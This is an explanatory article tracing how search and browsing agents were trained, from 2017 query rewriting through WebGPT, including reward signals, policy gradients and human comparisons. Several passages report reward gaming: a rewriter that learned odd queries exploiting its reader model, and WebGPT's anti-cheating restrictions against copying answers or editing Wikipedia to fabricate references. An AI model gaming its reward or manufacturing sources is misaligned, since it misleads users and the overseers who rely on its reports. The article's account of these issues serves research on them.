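# How models were trained to browse: from query rewriting in 2017 through WebGPT and GopherCite to today's search agents

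## What a browsing agent does and what can teach it

A browsing agent, or search agent, is a language model that looks things up before it answers. It writes a query for a search engine, reads the results, and then searches again, opens a page or writes an answer. The "deep research" products from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity are browsing agents that run many searches and then write a cited report.

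A language model first learns by predicting the next word of existing text, which rarely records the queries, dead ends and half-read pages behind an answer. Developers therefore teach browsing separately, and they need a training signal, which is any indication to the model that a query, an action or an answer was good. They can use several very different signals, which often lead to different judgments of the same search.

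### The loop

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple version of the loop. The model writes text until it produces a marker that closes a search query. Software around the model then cuts out the query, sends it to the search engine and pastes the results into the text, and the model continues writing. The loop ends when the model writes a final answer between another pair of markers or reaches a fixed limit on actions.

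Suppose someone asks, "Where was the engineer who designed the Harrow Point lighthouse born?" (The lighthouse, the engineer and all the pages below are inventions.) An agent might go about it like this:

1. It searches for "Harrow Point lighthouse engineer born". All ten results are tourist pages, and none names an engineer.
2. It searches for "who designed Harrow Point lighthouse". One of the ten results is a county history.
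3. It opens the county history and finds the designer's name, Edmund Varley.
4. It searches for "Edmund Varley engineer birthplace". The results include his obituary and an entry in a dictionary of engineers, which gives his birthplace as Port Ellery, Scotland.
5. It answers "Port Ellery, Scotland".

This full record, including any reasoning the model writes along the way, is a trajectory. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next action based on the question and the history so far. The rule for assigning these probabilities is called the policy, and training changes it. The probability of a query is the product of the probabilities of its parts, so if the model gives each of the five words in the second query an 80% chance, the whole query has a chance of about 33%. A reward is a number attached to all or part of a trajectory, and it is higher when things went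 well.

### Why the search engine blocks ordinary training

In most neural network training, a small change to one of the network's weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts) slightly changes the output and therefore the error. Calculus then gives the gradient, which shows how to adjust all the weights at once to reduce the error. This works only if every step from the weights to the error responds smoothly to small changes.

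In browsing, gradients cannot pass through the query or the search engine. A query consists of words, which cannot be changed by small amounts: there is no query one per cent of the way from "born" to "designed". Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Deep Research from the Perspective of Web Content Distribution Matching*, treat the engine as a "non-differentiable black-box function", since the agent gets a ranked list but has no access to the ranking's gradients or to the full index. Jin and colleagues give the same reason for ruling out end-to-end gradient descent. Secrecy is arguably the lesser obstacle, because even for a developer who owned the engine's code, the top-ten list would stay the same under most small changes and then change abruptly.

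### Copying a person, or learning by trial and error

One way round the obstacle is behaviour cloning, which requires no searching during training. People first do the task while software records them. Each recorded action becomes an ordinary training example, with the history before it as the input and the action as the correct output. The recording already contains the engine's results, so training doesn't need the engine. Training minimises the penalty −log π(a | h), where π(a | h) is the probability that the policy assigns to the person's action a after history h. If the policy assigns the person's query a probability of 20%, the penalty is 1.61; raising that probability to 50% reduces the penalty to 0.69.

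Copying demonstrations has known weaknesses. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning methods for robots and similar systems, distinguishes the difficulty of fitting several valid actions in one situation from drift, in which small errors lead the learner into situations that no demonstration covered. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) attributes drift to the learner's inability to recover from a mistake. In the worst case, the total loss grows with the square of the number of steps, so a task ten times as long can incur a hundred times the loss. Errors in searching probably do less damage than that, because an agent can follow a bad query with a better one. But the agent has to have learned to do so, and demonstrations by people who rarely make mistakes contain few examples of recovery.

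Reinforcement learning takes the other way round. The agent searches for itself, something scores the attempt, and training makes the actions in good attempts more likely and those in bad attempts less likely. The usual method, the policy gradient, changes the weights after each action in proportion to

(R − b) × ∇ log π(a | h)

The first factor, R − b, sets how far the weights move and whether they move forwards or backwards along the direction given by the second factor, which makes the action more likely. R is the reward, and b is a baseline, roughly the reward that the current policy would expect on this question. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and answers questions like the lighthouse one correctly 30% of the time. With a baseline of 0.3, a correct attempt raises the probability of its actions with a strength of 0.7, and a failed attempt lowers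 it with a strength of 0.3.

None of this requires differentiating the search engine. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains why. The probability of a whole trajectory is the product of the policy's probabilities for its actions and the environment's probabilities for its responses. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the environment's terms do not contain the policy's weights, so their gradient with respect to those weights is zero. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2015) notes that the gradient estimate remains valid when choices are discrete, as the words in a query are, and when the score is discontinuous.

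The method is also similar to behaviour cloning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the method as supervised learning in which the labels are the learner's own actions, each weighted by how well it turned out.

The drawback is that the gradient estimate is noisy. It comes from a handful of attempts, and a different handful would give a different estimate. Subtracting the baseline reduces this noise. It also leaves the estimate correct on average, because one action's probability can rise only if others fall, so an equal push on every action cancels out. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) recommends using a baseline because it is an easy way to reduce the variance.

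If every attempt at a question fails, the reward and the baseline both settle at zero and the agent learns nothing from that question. A single reward for the whole trajectory also raises or lowers the probability of every action together, so a correct answer about Varley would make the useless first query more likely along with the good fourth one. The difference between the two queries emerges only over many attempts.

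### Five verdicts on the lighthouse search

**Recall** is the share of the relevant documents that a search brings back. *Task-Oriented Query Reformulation with Reinforcement Learning* (Nogueira and Cho, 2017) computes it over the top K results, dividing the number of relevant documents among them by the total number of relevant documents. Suppose four pages are marked as relevant to the lighthouse question: the county history, the dictionary entry, the obituary and an engineering society's membership roll. With K at ten, the first query finds none of them and scores 0, the second finds one and scores 0.25, and the fourth step's query finds two and scores 0.5. Opening the county history gets no score because that step is not a search. Recall also doesn't depend on the agent's answer, so the last query would still score 0.5 if the agent then wrote down the wrong town.

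**Agreement with a person's next action** can penalise a sensible agent. Suppose that at the second step the recorded person typed "Harrow Point lighthouse architect" and found the same county history. The agent's query worked just as well, yet behaviour cloning would treat the person's wording as the correct output and shift probability towards it. More demonstrations reduce this problem, since people word queries differently, but they do not remove it, because the method compares only the actions and not their results.

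**A preference between two answers** depends only on the answers, not on the steps that produced them. Show a person "Port Ellery, Scotland" beside a sentence that names Varley, gives the town and cites the dictionary entry, and the person will probably choose the sentence because it is easier to check. Preferences can therefore reward clarity and sourcing, which no answer key covers. But they depend on what the person notices, so a fluent answer with the wrong town could beat a curt correct one. Human comparisons are also slow to collect, so developers often train a reward model to predict them, as Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) did in *WebGPT*. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) also object, in *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems*, that methods that train directly on fixed pairs of preferred and rejected text cannot trace a later success or failure back to an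 earlier search.

**A match with a known answer** can be scored without a person once the answer key exists. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), a reading-comprehension dataset, defines two versions, both of which ignore punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". One of them, exact match, gives 1 if the answer is identical to any accepted answer and 0 otherwise. If the key for the lighthouse question holds only "Port Ellery", then "Port Ellery, Scotland" scores 0. A policy-gradient update with the baseline of 0.3 would then make all five actions less likely, even though the search succeeded.

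Token-level F1 is more lenient. It treats both answers as bags of words, ignoring their order. Precision is the share of the agent's words that appear in the key, here 2 of 3. Recall (of words here, rather than documents) is the share of the key's words that appear in the agent's answer, here 2 of 2. F1 is twice their product divided by their sum, which comes to 0.8. Because F1 measures only word overlap, a wrong answer can still get partial credit. "Port Marden", a different town, has a precision and a recall of one half each and scores 0.5.

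These problems occur in real data too. When Rajpurkar and colleagues scored one person's answers against those of other people, exact match was 77.0% and F1 was 86.8%. Most of the mismatches came from inessential words, such as "movement of the monsoon trough" where others had "monsoon trough". *Quasar* (2017), a dataset for answering questions by search, reports that human testers lost marks for entering "0" instead of "zero", which F1 would also mark wrong.

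Grading against an answer key can also be too lenient, because an agent can answer correctly without finding the answer in its search. In *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026) checked 9,000 training questions against the copy of Wikipedia that their agents searched, and found no supporting evidence there for 3,321 of them. An agent trained on exact match still answered 1,697 of those correctly at least once. It answered 831 correctly on every attempt, which produced no update because no attempt scored above the average. On the other 866, close to a tenth of the training set, some attempts succeeded and others failed, so training reinforced the searches that came before a remembered or lucky answer.

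**A grade for one step** is meant to credit the steps that helped produce the answer. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) describes a method that scores each query for novelty and usefulness; the first lighthouse query would count as new but useless. *OASES* (2026) credits each search by how much it improves the model's ability to answer, measured with trial answers. If those answers are scored by an all-or-nothing match, the fourth step gets all the credit, because the birthplace turns up only there. The search that led to Varley's name gets none, although the model could not have written the fourth query without it.

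### Two questions for any training signal

The five verdicts differ in what is judged (a query, an action or an answer) and in who or what judges it (a formula, a person, a learned model or an answer key). Both are useful to check in any new system, and they largely determine what somebody has to prepare before training can start.

| Signal | Object of the judgment | Judge | Needed beforehand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
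| Document recall | A query | A formula | A list of relevant documents for each question |
| Agreement with a demonstration | An action | A person, through a recording | Recorded browsing sessions |
| Preference comparison | An answer | A person, or a model trained on people's choices | Pairs of answers with a person's choice |
| Exact match or F1 | An answer | An answer key | Questions with short, known answers |
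| Step grade | A query or other single step | A formula or a learned model | A way to grade unfinished work |

The last column partly explains the appeal of answer keys. Li and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning needs no expert trajectories, only questions, correct answers and a reliable way to compare answers. But comparing answers reliably can be difficult, and the approach is limited to questions with a short correct answer, which excludes questions like "What are the arguments for and against rent control?"

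A developer also can't assume that improving one signal improves the rest. Zhao and colleagues trained the same model with four methods of assigning credit and tested each version on 2,000 further questions. The version with the best queries found 49.6% of the supporting documents per search, made 1.67 searches per question and got 63.5% of the answers exactly right. Another version found only 43.1% per search and often retrieved documents it already had, but it searched 3 times per question and got slightly more answers right, 66.1%.

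## Learning to query by trial and error, 2016 to 2021

Before WebGPT, several research groups trained search agents on rewards computed by a formula. They took answer keys and lists of relevant documents from existing data, such as Wikipedia's section headings and old *Jeopardy!* clues, so nobody had to judge or record searches. The agents beat a plain search engine, usually by a few points. But much of the gain came from parts of the systems that did not learn by trial and error, and in 2021 an agent that copied ready-made search sessions clearly outscored one that learned from rewards.

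### Two forerunners

Narasimhan, Yala and Barzilay (2016), in *Improving Information Extraction by Acquiring External Evidence with Reinforcement Learning*, built an agent to fill in a database of shootings from news reports, including the shooter's name, the numbers killed and wounded, and the city. The researchers had only 306 source articles to train on, and a simple extractor often missed a fact because of its wording, as when a report mentioned a couple and four children but never gave the total of six. Another outlet might state the number plainly, so the agent searched for more articles on the same event. At each step it decided which newly extracted values to accept and which query template to use next. A template was the original headline, alone or with a few extra words such as "police" and "arrested".

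The agent learned through a Q-network, which estimates how much future reward each possible action will lead to, and it usually took the action with the highest estimate. The reward for each step was the change in the accuracy of the extracted values, minus 0.001 to discourage long searches. Accuracy on the number killed rose from 69.7% with the extractor alone to 77.6%, and accuracy on the city rose from 53.7% to 65.6%. When the researchers instead gave a single reward at the end of each search, the two figures fell to 62.3% and 52.7%, below those of the extractor alone. The agent had little freedom, however, since it never composed a query and the researchers had downloaded all the articles before training began.

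*End-to-End Goal-Driven Web Navigation* (Nogueira and Cho, 2016) presents a task in which an agent navigates a website by following links. The accompanying software, WebNav, turns a website into a graph of pages and links. In the Wikipedia version, the agent starts at a page listing broad topics, receives one to four sentences from an article, and has to reach a page that contains them. Its reward is 1 if it stops on such a page and 0 otherwise.

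The agents learned by behaviour cloning rather than from this reward, although the reward was easy to compute. They imitated example paths that the software had generated by following links at random. With four-sentence queries and up to 16 links to follow, the best agent succeeded 28.2% of the time. Five human volunteers succeeded 5.0% of the time, though they tired quickly and had no training in the task.

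In his doctoral thesis, *Learning Representations and Agents for Information Retrieval*, Nogueira (2019) explains that using the reward from the start is difficult because an untrained agent almost never reaches the right page, so most of its attempts earn zero. He therefore trained an improved agent first on the example paths and then on the reward. The second stage raised its success rate on the same task from 29.9% to 30.9%.

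### Choosing the words of a query

In 2017 Nogueira and Cho moved from links to search queries. Their search engine was Lucene, an open-source program, with a standard ranking formula called BM25. BM25 scores a document by the query words it contains and gives rare words more weight, so it can miss a relevant document that uses different words. An old remedy, pseudo-relevance feedback, assumes that the first results are roughly on topic and adds prominent words from them to the query. Nogueira and Cho kept this idea but trained a network to pick the words:

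1. The system sends the user's query to the engine.
2. It collects candidate terms, which are the words of the query plus the first 300 words of each of the top seven Wikipedia articles. (In training, it used one of the seven at random, which made learning faster.)
3. The network gives each candidate a probability of selection.
4. The system joins the selected words into a new query and searches again.
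5. The reward is the recall of the new query over the top 40 results.

The probability of selecting a term t for an original query q₀ is

P(t | q₀) = σ(Uᵀ tanh(W[φ(q₀); φ(t)] + b))

Here φ(q₀) is a list of numbers that summarises the query, and φ(t) does the same for the candidate and its neighbouring words. W, U and b are weights adjusted during training, and σ converts any number into a probability. The system decides separately whether to keep each candidate. In training, it chooses at random according to these probabilities, so it sometimes tries words with low probabilities. In use, it keeps every word whose probability exceeds a fixed threshold.

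They trained the network with REINFORCE, the basic form of the policy gradient. It minimises

(R − R̄) × Σ −log P(t | q₀)

where R is the recall and the sum runs over the selected words. The baseline R̄ comes from a second network, the value network, which looks at the query and the candidates and predicts the recall. It learns by reducing 0.1 × (R − R̄)².

In the lighthouse example, which has four relevant pages, the candidates might include "lighthouse" with a probability of 0.9, "county" with 0.2 and "parking" with 0.3. If the random draw selects the first two, and the new query brings two of the four relevant pages into the top 40, R is 0.5. If the value network had predicted 0.3, the difference is 0.2. The loss is then 0.2 × (0.105 + 1.609), or about 0.34, and nearly all of it comes from "county", the less probable choice.

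If the number inside σ were a separate adjustable score for each word, a step of size 1 would change a selected word's score by (R − R̄) × (1 − P). (Real steps are far smaller, and all words share the same weights.) For "county" that is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, which would raise its probability from 0.20 to about 0.23. The score of "lighthouse" would rise by only 0.02, moving its probability from 0.900 to 0.902. If the new query had found nothing, R − R̄ would have been −0.3 and the probability of "county" would have dropped to about 0.16. "Parking" would not change in either case, because the sum covers only selected words. Leaving a word out is also a choice, and the full policy gradient would include a term for it, but the published loss does not.

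Early in their experiments, the probabilities became so extreme that the network stopped trying new words. Nogueira and Cho therefore added an entropy term, −Σ P log P over all candidates, with a weight of 0.001. Entropy is close to zero when every probability is near 0 or 1, so rewarding it keeps some choices open. (The formula in their paper has the opposite sign and would punish entropy, but their explanation makes the intention clear.)

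All three of their datasets got their relevance labels without human judges:

- In TREC-CAR, a query is the title of a Wikipedia article followed by one of its section headings, such as "Sea Turtle, Diet", and the relevant documents are the paragraphs of that section.
- In the *Jeopardy!* set, the query is a clue from the television quiz, and the only relevant document is the Wikipedia article whose title is the answer.
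- In the academic set, the query is the title of a paper, and the relevant documents are the papers it cites.

Recall over the top 40 results, in per cent, was as follows:

| Method | TREC-CAR | *Jeopardy!* | Academic papers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original query | 43.6 | 23.4 | 12.9 |
| Classical expansion (relevance model) | 45.1 | 30.5 | 12.3 |
| Supervised word selection | 45.3 | 31.1 | 14.0 |
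| Reinforcement learning | 47.9 | 33.7 | 15.1 |
| Oracle for reinforcement learning | 55.9 | 42.4 | 24.6 |

The relevance model is a form of pseudo-relevance feedback that picks words by a formula and needs no labelled data. On *Jeopardy!* it gained 7.1 points over the original query, compared with 10.3 for reinforcement learning, so most of the gain there came from simply adding words. But on the academic papers it did slightly worse than no expansion.

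The supervised version is the fairer test of the training signal. Nogueira and Cho added each candidate word to the query on its own and labelled it useful if recall rose by more than half a per cent of its previous value. They then trained a network to predict the labels. When both versions used the same kind of network, reinforcement learning was ahead by 2.0, 2.3 and 0.9 points on the three datasets. This is probably partly because the reward was based on the whole query, so it could credit words that help only in combination, which labels based on single words miss. On *Jeopardy!*, even a perfect predictor of the labels would have reached only 38.8%.

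The oracle in the last row is an estimate of how much better word selection could get. Nogueira and Cho split the test questions into small groups and trained a separate model on each group until its reward stopped rising, in effect letting it memorise good queries. The estimate is cautious because even these models may have missed better queries. Nogueira and Cho suspected that the gap between the oracle and the real system arose because a good selection strategy is hard to learn and little information about the search engine is available.

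Because the network was rewarded for recall, which does not fall when a query contains a harmless extra word, it often selected words like "the", and the best version's queries averaged 47 words. A variant that picked words one at a time, and so could consider those it had already picked, needed only 15 words and lost at most half a point of recall. Networks trained on different datasets expanded the same query differently. Given the name of a community college in Connecticut, the *Jeopardy!* network added proper nouns such as "Tunxis", which might be the answer to a clue, while the academic one added broad topics such as "library" and "arts center".

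Training took eight to ten days on a single graphics processor. The system could rewrite a query repeatedly, but rewriting it more than once brought no significant improvement, so in practice the agent searched once, chose some words and searched again.

### Questions written for a machine reader

In *Ask the Right Questions* (2017), Buck, Bulian and colleagues based their agent's reward on the answer instead of the documents. The agent stood between the user and BiDAF, a neural network that reads a passage and copies out the stretch of text most likely to answer a question. It rewrote the question in many ways, gave each version to BiDAF and picked one of the answers, a method the researchers called active question answering.

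They used SearchQA, a dataset of more than 140,000 *Jeopardy!* clues, each with its answer and the snippets Google had returned for it. BiDAF read the top ten snippets. Rewriting a question did not start a new search, so BiDAF still read the same snippets, though it might copy out different words from them. For about one question in ten, those snippets did not contain the answer, so no rewriting could help.

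Unlike Nogueira and Cho's network, the rewriter composed whole questions from a vocabulary of about 16,000 word pieces. Choosing word pieces at random would almost never produce a sensible question, so Buck and colleagues started from a translation model. They trained it on United Nations documents in six languages and then used it to translate from English into English. It did this poorly, turning "What month, day and year did Super Bowl 50 take place?" into "What month and year goes back to the morning and year?" After further training on 1.5 million pairs of similar questions, the model produced "What year did superbowl take place?"

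The rewriter was then trained with reinforcement learning, while BiDAF's weights stayed fixed. The reward for a rewrite was the token-level F1 between BiDAF's answer and the correct answer to the original question. The baseline was the average reward over several rewrites of that question. The update also included an entropy term, because the rewriter could otherwise produce the same meaningless question for every input. That question would still get some reward, since BiDAF had learned what *Jeopardy!* answers tend to look like and sometimes gave the correct one whatever the question was.

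The last step was to train a separate answer selector. The rewriter produced 20 versions of each training question, BiDAF answered them, and the selector learned to predict which answers would score above the average for that question. This was ordinary supervised learning, with labels computed from the answer key.

Buck and colleagues report a gain of 11.4 points of F1 over BiDAF with the original questions, although the test scores in their results table, 34.6 and 45.6, differ by 11.0. Reinforcement learning accounts for roughly three points of the gain. The rewriter's single best version of each question scored 36.8, only 2.2 points above no rewriting. The translation model without reinforcement learning scored 31.0 with its best version, worse than leaving the question alone, but 42.9 with 20 versions and a selector. A system that simply dropped words from the question scored 42.8. About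 eight of the eleven points could therefore be gained without reinforcement learning, by asking in 20 different ways and choosing well among the answers.

The rewrites were strange. *Analyzing Language Learned by an Active Question Answering Agent* (Buck, Bulian and colleagues, 2018) compared them with the translation model's versions. SearchQA reduces the clue "Gandhi was deeply influenced by this count who wrote 'War and Peace'" to "gandhi deeply influenced count wrote war peace". The translation model turned this into "Who influenced count wrote war?", which at least resembles a question. After reinforcement learning, the rewriter produced "What is name gandhi gandhi influence wrote peace peace?"

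This was typical, as 99.8% of the top rewrites began with "What is name". The translation model had used that opening only nine times, and it never occurred in the original questions. Buck and colleagues guess that the rewrites began this way because virtually all the answers are names of some kind. The rewrites were also longer than the translation model's (11.9 words against 6.3) and repeated more words.

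They recognised two old search-engine techniques in these habits. One is term re-weighting, in which classical engines give more weight to a word that occurs often in a text but rarely in the collection as a whole. The rewriter approximated this by favouring rarer words and repeating them. The other is stemming, which reduces the forms of a word to a common root so that, for example, "influence" matches "influenced". The rewriter preferred singulars to plurals, and 12.5% of its questions contained variant forms of a word. It also invented words, such as "densey" for "dense", which BiDAF could still use because it reads words partly letter by letter.

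The reward did not favour natural English, because F1 depended only on BiDAF's answer, and repeating a word gave BiDAF more chances to connect the question with the right snippet. Buck and colleagues suspect that BiDAF worked less by understanding questions than by ranking snippets by how well they matched. If so, techniques from document search would help. A paraphrasing test supports the view that the rewriter adapted to BiDAF. After reinforcement learning, its score for similarity to human paraphrases fell from 11.4 to 8.6, while the F1 of its best rewrites rose from 31.0 to 36.8.

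### A stronger reader removes the gain

If rewriting mainly made up for one particular reader's weaknesses, a better reader should need it less. Nogueira, Bulian and Ciaramita (2018) found evidence for this in *Learning to Coordinate Multiple Reinforcement Learning Agents for Diverse Query Reformulation*, although they were trying to improve rewriting. They trained ten rewriters, each on a different tenth of the data, and another network to combine their results. This cut training time from ten days to one and made the rewrites more varied. With BiDAF as the reader, F1 on SearchQA rose from 45.6 to 49.0.

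Then they replaced BiDAF with BERT, a language model that Google had already trained on a large amount of general text. BERT scored 69.1 both with the original questions and with the ten rewriters. Some of the rewrites led to better answers, since a perfect selector would have reached 75.4, but the trained selector did not reliably pick them.

The results were similar for document search. With BERT ranking the results, the ten rewriters found 62.7% of the *Jeopardy!* articles in the top 40. The relevance model, which used no reinforcement learning, found 61.5% with the same BERT ranking.

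Nogueira later worked on improving the search engine itself. The later part of his thesis adds a BERT-like ranker and a model that predicts which questions a document might answer and appends them to the document before indexing. Together these could double the retrieval effectiveness of a standard engine, whereas his first query rewriter had improved recall by 5 to 20 per cent over strong baselines. Both additions learned from labelled examples rather than by trial and error.

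### Copied sessions against learning from scratch

Adolphs, Boerschinger and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Search Engines with Interactive Agents*, built two agents that could read some results, adjust the query and read again for up to 20 steps, which none of the earlier query rewriters had done. One agent learned from demonstrations and the other mainly from rewards. Both worked on the same questions with the same engine, again Lucene with BM25.

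Adolphs and colleagues had no recordings of expert searches to copy, so they generated demonstrations from questions with known answers. They first ran an "ideal" query that included the answer, to see which words occurred in good results. Then, starting from the plain question, a program tried hundreds of small changes to the query. It could add a word, give a word more or less weight, or require or exclude a word. It could only promote words that appeared in both the current results and the ideal ones, so that an agent that doesn't know the answer could take the same steps. The program kept whichever change raised the score most and repeated the process until no change raised it further. They called the result a Rocchio session, after the inventor of a classic method for improving queries.

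For the question "who won season 2 great british baking show", the engine first returned pages about the American version of the show. The program gave extra weight to "final", then required "bake" and then "2" in the title. The score rose from 0.040 to 0.552, and the top results named the winner, Joanne Wheatley. When all types of change were allowed, the program produced almost 300,000 such steps from about 77,000 training questions.

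The score combined three measures to make it harder for an agent to exploit any one of them. One fifth of the score depended on whether the top five passages contained the answer, with more credit for higher positions. Three fifths depended on whether a BERT reader extracted exactly the right answer from those passages, and the remaining fifth depended on another BERT model's confidence in them. The reward for each step was the change in this score.

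The first agent was T5, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters. It learned by behaviour cloning to predict the next change to the query, given the question, the changes so far and the top five results. The second agent was based on MuZero, a system known for mastering Go, chess and Atari games. MuZero learns a model of how its environment responds and uses it to plan ahead. The search agent simulated 100 continuations before each step. It started without demonstrations and learned from the step rewards.

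| System | Ranking quality (NDCG@5) | Top passage contains the answer | Exact match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BM25, one search | 21.51 | 28.67 | 28.53 |
| BM25, results reordered by BERT | 24.82 | 44.93 | 41.14 |
| MuZero | 32.23 | 47.97 | 32.60 |
| T5 | 44.27 | 52.60 | 44.04 |
| Rocchio sessions | 65.24 | 73.74 | 62.35 |

T5 was ahead on every measure. MuZero found better passages than BM25 but produced fewer correct answers than a single search with reordered results. Adolphs and colleagues point out that the reader had trained only on ordinary BM25 results, while both agents retrieved passages from much further down the ranking. The last row shows how the demonstrations scored with access to the correct answer, so it is a rough upper limit rather than a competing system.

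The researchers attribute T5's lead mainly to the model itself. T5 had a hundred times as many parameters as MuZero's network, which had 110 million, and was pretrained on more text. It also had access to every word of its input as it generated text, while MuZero's predictions were each based on a single summary vector. The demonstrations T5 learned to imitate were also of high quality. Given these differences, the comparison cannot show that training on demonstrations works better than training on reward. A later section discusses that question.

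The researchers had to restrict MuZero with a hand-written grammar of permitted changes to the query. At the beginning of training, half of its sessions also included hints, derived from the known answer, about which words to promote or avoid. The researchers withdrew these hints gradually over a million steps. Despite this help, MuZero ended up using only one type of action, doubling the weight of a word.

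T5 had not learned to recover from mistakes, which is the usual weakness of behaviour cloning. One version could make every type of change to a query. Given a question about the last basketball player drafted out of "highschool", it began by requiring results to contain that word. This excluded the useful pages, which had "high school" as two words, and the agent had no way to undo the requirement. The Rocchio sessions contained only steps that had raised the score, so they had no examples of recovery. The version in the table could change only the weights of words, which reorders results without excluding any. On the same question, it gave extra weight to "draftees" and then to a player's name, and its score rose from 0.081 to 0.946.

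### What an automatic reward could not supply

A formula can score a query, but the agent has to come up with the query first. Most of these agents chose from a limited set of options: templates in 2016, words from the first results in 2017, and small edits in 2021. The options were limited because trial and error over all of English would have been too slow, as Nogueira and Cho noted when they restricted their network to words from the retrieved documents. Buck and colleagues let their agent write freely, but they had to start with a translation model, and the agent never searched. T5 could have written anything, but it learned only the edits in its demonstrations. Adolphs and colleagues observed that their agents could not broaden a question or completely rephrase it, as people do, and said they did not know where to get training data for this.

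The question-answering systems also used a separate reader model to copy a short phrase out of a passage as the answer. The policy did not weigh sources or explain answers, and it was not rewarded for doing so. The rewards were rough even as measures of relevance. Adolphs and colleagues counted a passage as relevant if it contained the answer's words, a test that cannot distinguish a passage that supports the answer from one that happens to mention it. They described their reward as an imperfect stand-in for what people find relevant and suggested learning from human searchers. As an example, they cited WebGPT, for which OpenAI had recorded people browsing the web.

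## How WebGPT was built and trained

OpenAI published WebGPT in December 2021. It was a version of the company's language model GPT-3 that could use a simple web browser. It answered open-ended questions in about a paragraph, with references. Adolphs and colleagues' agents could make only small edits to a query, whereas WebGPT could type any query, open pages and select what to keep from them. OpenAI trained it on recordings of people using the browser and on people's choices between pairs of answers.

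John Schulman, one of WebGPT's leaders, said on the podcast Talk RL in 2022 that the project's first version answered trivia questions, and that web search worked so easily on them that the team moved on to long answers. These could no longer be checked against a list of correct answers. Most of the new questions came from ELI5, a dataset drawn from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", where people ask things like why society decided that certain words are "bad". Automatic scores can compare an answer's wording with that of a reference answer, but earlier research had found such scores meaningless on ELI5. Nakano and colleagues give this as their reason for using human comparisons as their main measure of quality.

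The team also wanted to study truthfulness. Jacob Hilton, who helped lead the project, describes WebGPT in *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI* (2022) as an early attempt at a model that rarely makes "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have known this. He would not have expected a version aimed purely at capability to focus nearly as much on human feedback, so the choice of training signal partly reflected the team's research aim.

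### A browser made of text

In its early years, OpenAI had tried to train agents to control a browser from screen pixels, which Schulman recalls as "way too early". By 2021, a language model could read the text of a page instead. WebGPT's software sent queries to Microsoft's Bing, reduced each page to plain text, numbered the links and displayed one section of the page at a time. Nakano and colleagues left ranking pages to Bing so they could focus on teaching the model to use a search engine, which people do well and a language model can imitate.

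At each step the model received a written description of the browser and replied with one command. In an example from Nakano and colleagues, the question is how to train the neighbourhood crows to bring gifts. The description gives the question, a passage that the model has already quoted from a page called "Gifts From Crows", and its four past actions: a search, a click, a quote and a return to the results. Below these are the title and visible text of the current page and the number of actions left, 96. The model could choose among these commands:

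| Command | Effect |
| --- | --- |
| Search, with a query | Sends the query to Bing and shows the results |
| Click, with a link number | Opens the linked page |
| Find in page, with some text | Jumps to the next place where the text occurs |
| Quote, with some text | Saves the text as a reference if it occurs on the page |
| Scroll up or down, by one to three steps | Moves through the page |
| Top | Returns to the start of the page |
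| Back | Returns to the previous page |
| End: answer | Stops browsing and starts the answer |
| End: nonsense, or End: controversial | Stops without an answer |

The software ignored anything else the model wrote, but still counted it as an action.

WebGPT started each step with a fresh context, and its only memory of what it had read was the current description. In *Search-R1*, by contrast, the results accumulate in one growing text. If WebGPT scrolled past a useful paragraph without quoting it, the paragraph was lost unless the model returned to the page. Quoting was therefore a way to take notes as well as collect references. Starting fresh at each step also suits behaviour cloning, because each step makes a self-contained training example with one description and one command.

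A quote had to match the text of the page, apart from capitalization and spacing, so the model could not invent a passage. The software stored each quote as a reference, with the page's title and web domain. Browsing continued until the model gave an end command, ran out of actions or reached a limit on the total length of its references. If it had at least one reference by then, it moved to a separate answering phase, in which it received only the question and its references and wrote the answer from those.

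Some of the software's restrictions prevented cheating. It removed links to Reddit and Quora, from which the model might have copied an answer, and blocked any page that shared a run of ten words with the question or the reference answer. The model also could not fill in forms. Nakano and colleagues point out that it could otherwise have edited Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference, and reinforcement learning would probably have strengthened this behavior if the model had ever done it by chance.

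### Demonstrations to teach the commands

GPT-3 could already read and summarise a passage, but it had not been trained on the format of the browser's commands. OpenAI therefore hired people to answer questions with the browser and recorded 6,209 demonstrations, 5,711 of them on ELI5 questions. The demonstrators used a graphical version that gave them nearly the same information and actions as the model. It left out the list of past actions, since they could remember their own. A demonstration took about 15 minutes on average, or roughly 1,550 hours in total.

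Nakano and colleagues then applied behaviour cloning to three sizes of GPT-3, with 760 million, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. They decided when to stop training by watching the score that a reward model, trained on human preferences, gave to the answers. This score usually kept rising after the model had stopped getting better at predicting demonstrations it had not seen, which is when developers often stop this kind of training.

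The WebGPT team did not expect copying human demonstrations to be enough. This training does not directly optimise for good answers, and they thought it unlikely to take a model far beyond human performance. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) had explained the problem in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, which dealt with summarising Reddit posts. Training a model to predict human text does not treat inventing a fact as a worse error than choosing a different synonym. It also teaches the model to imitate poor examples along with good ones.

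For the rest of WebGPT's training, OpenAI closely followed the method of Stiennon and colleagues. It collected human choices between outputs, trained a reward model on those choices and then optimized for higher scores from the reward model. OpenAI had used an earlier form of this method in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), where people picked the best of four texts.

### References for the judges

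OpenAI collected 21,548 comparisons for WebGPT. In each one, a labeler (a person hired to judge answers) saw two answers to the same question, each with its references, and decided which was more useful overall. A comparison took about 10 minutes on average, so together they took about 3,600 hours, more than twice as long as the demonstrations.

The labelers had to decide whether each claim in an answer was supported, meaning that a reliable reference backed it up or that it was common knowledge. Most of them were graduates, but few people could judge all the answers from their own knowledge, because ELI5 questions range over science, history and current events. Nakano and colleagues did not want them to research each claim independently, which would have been difficult and subjective. The references made the task easier. Whether a claim was supported was also a clearer question than whether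 it was true, so different labelers were more likely to agree, and the reward model learned more from each comparison.

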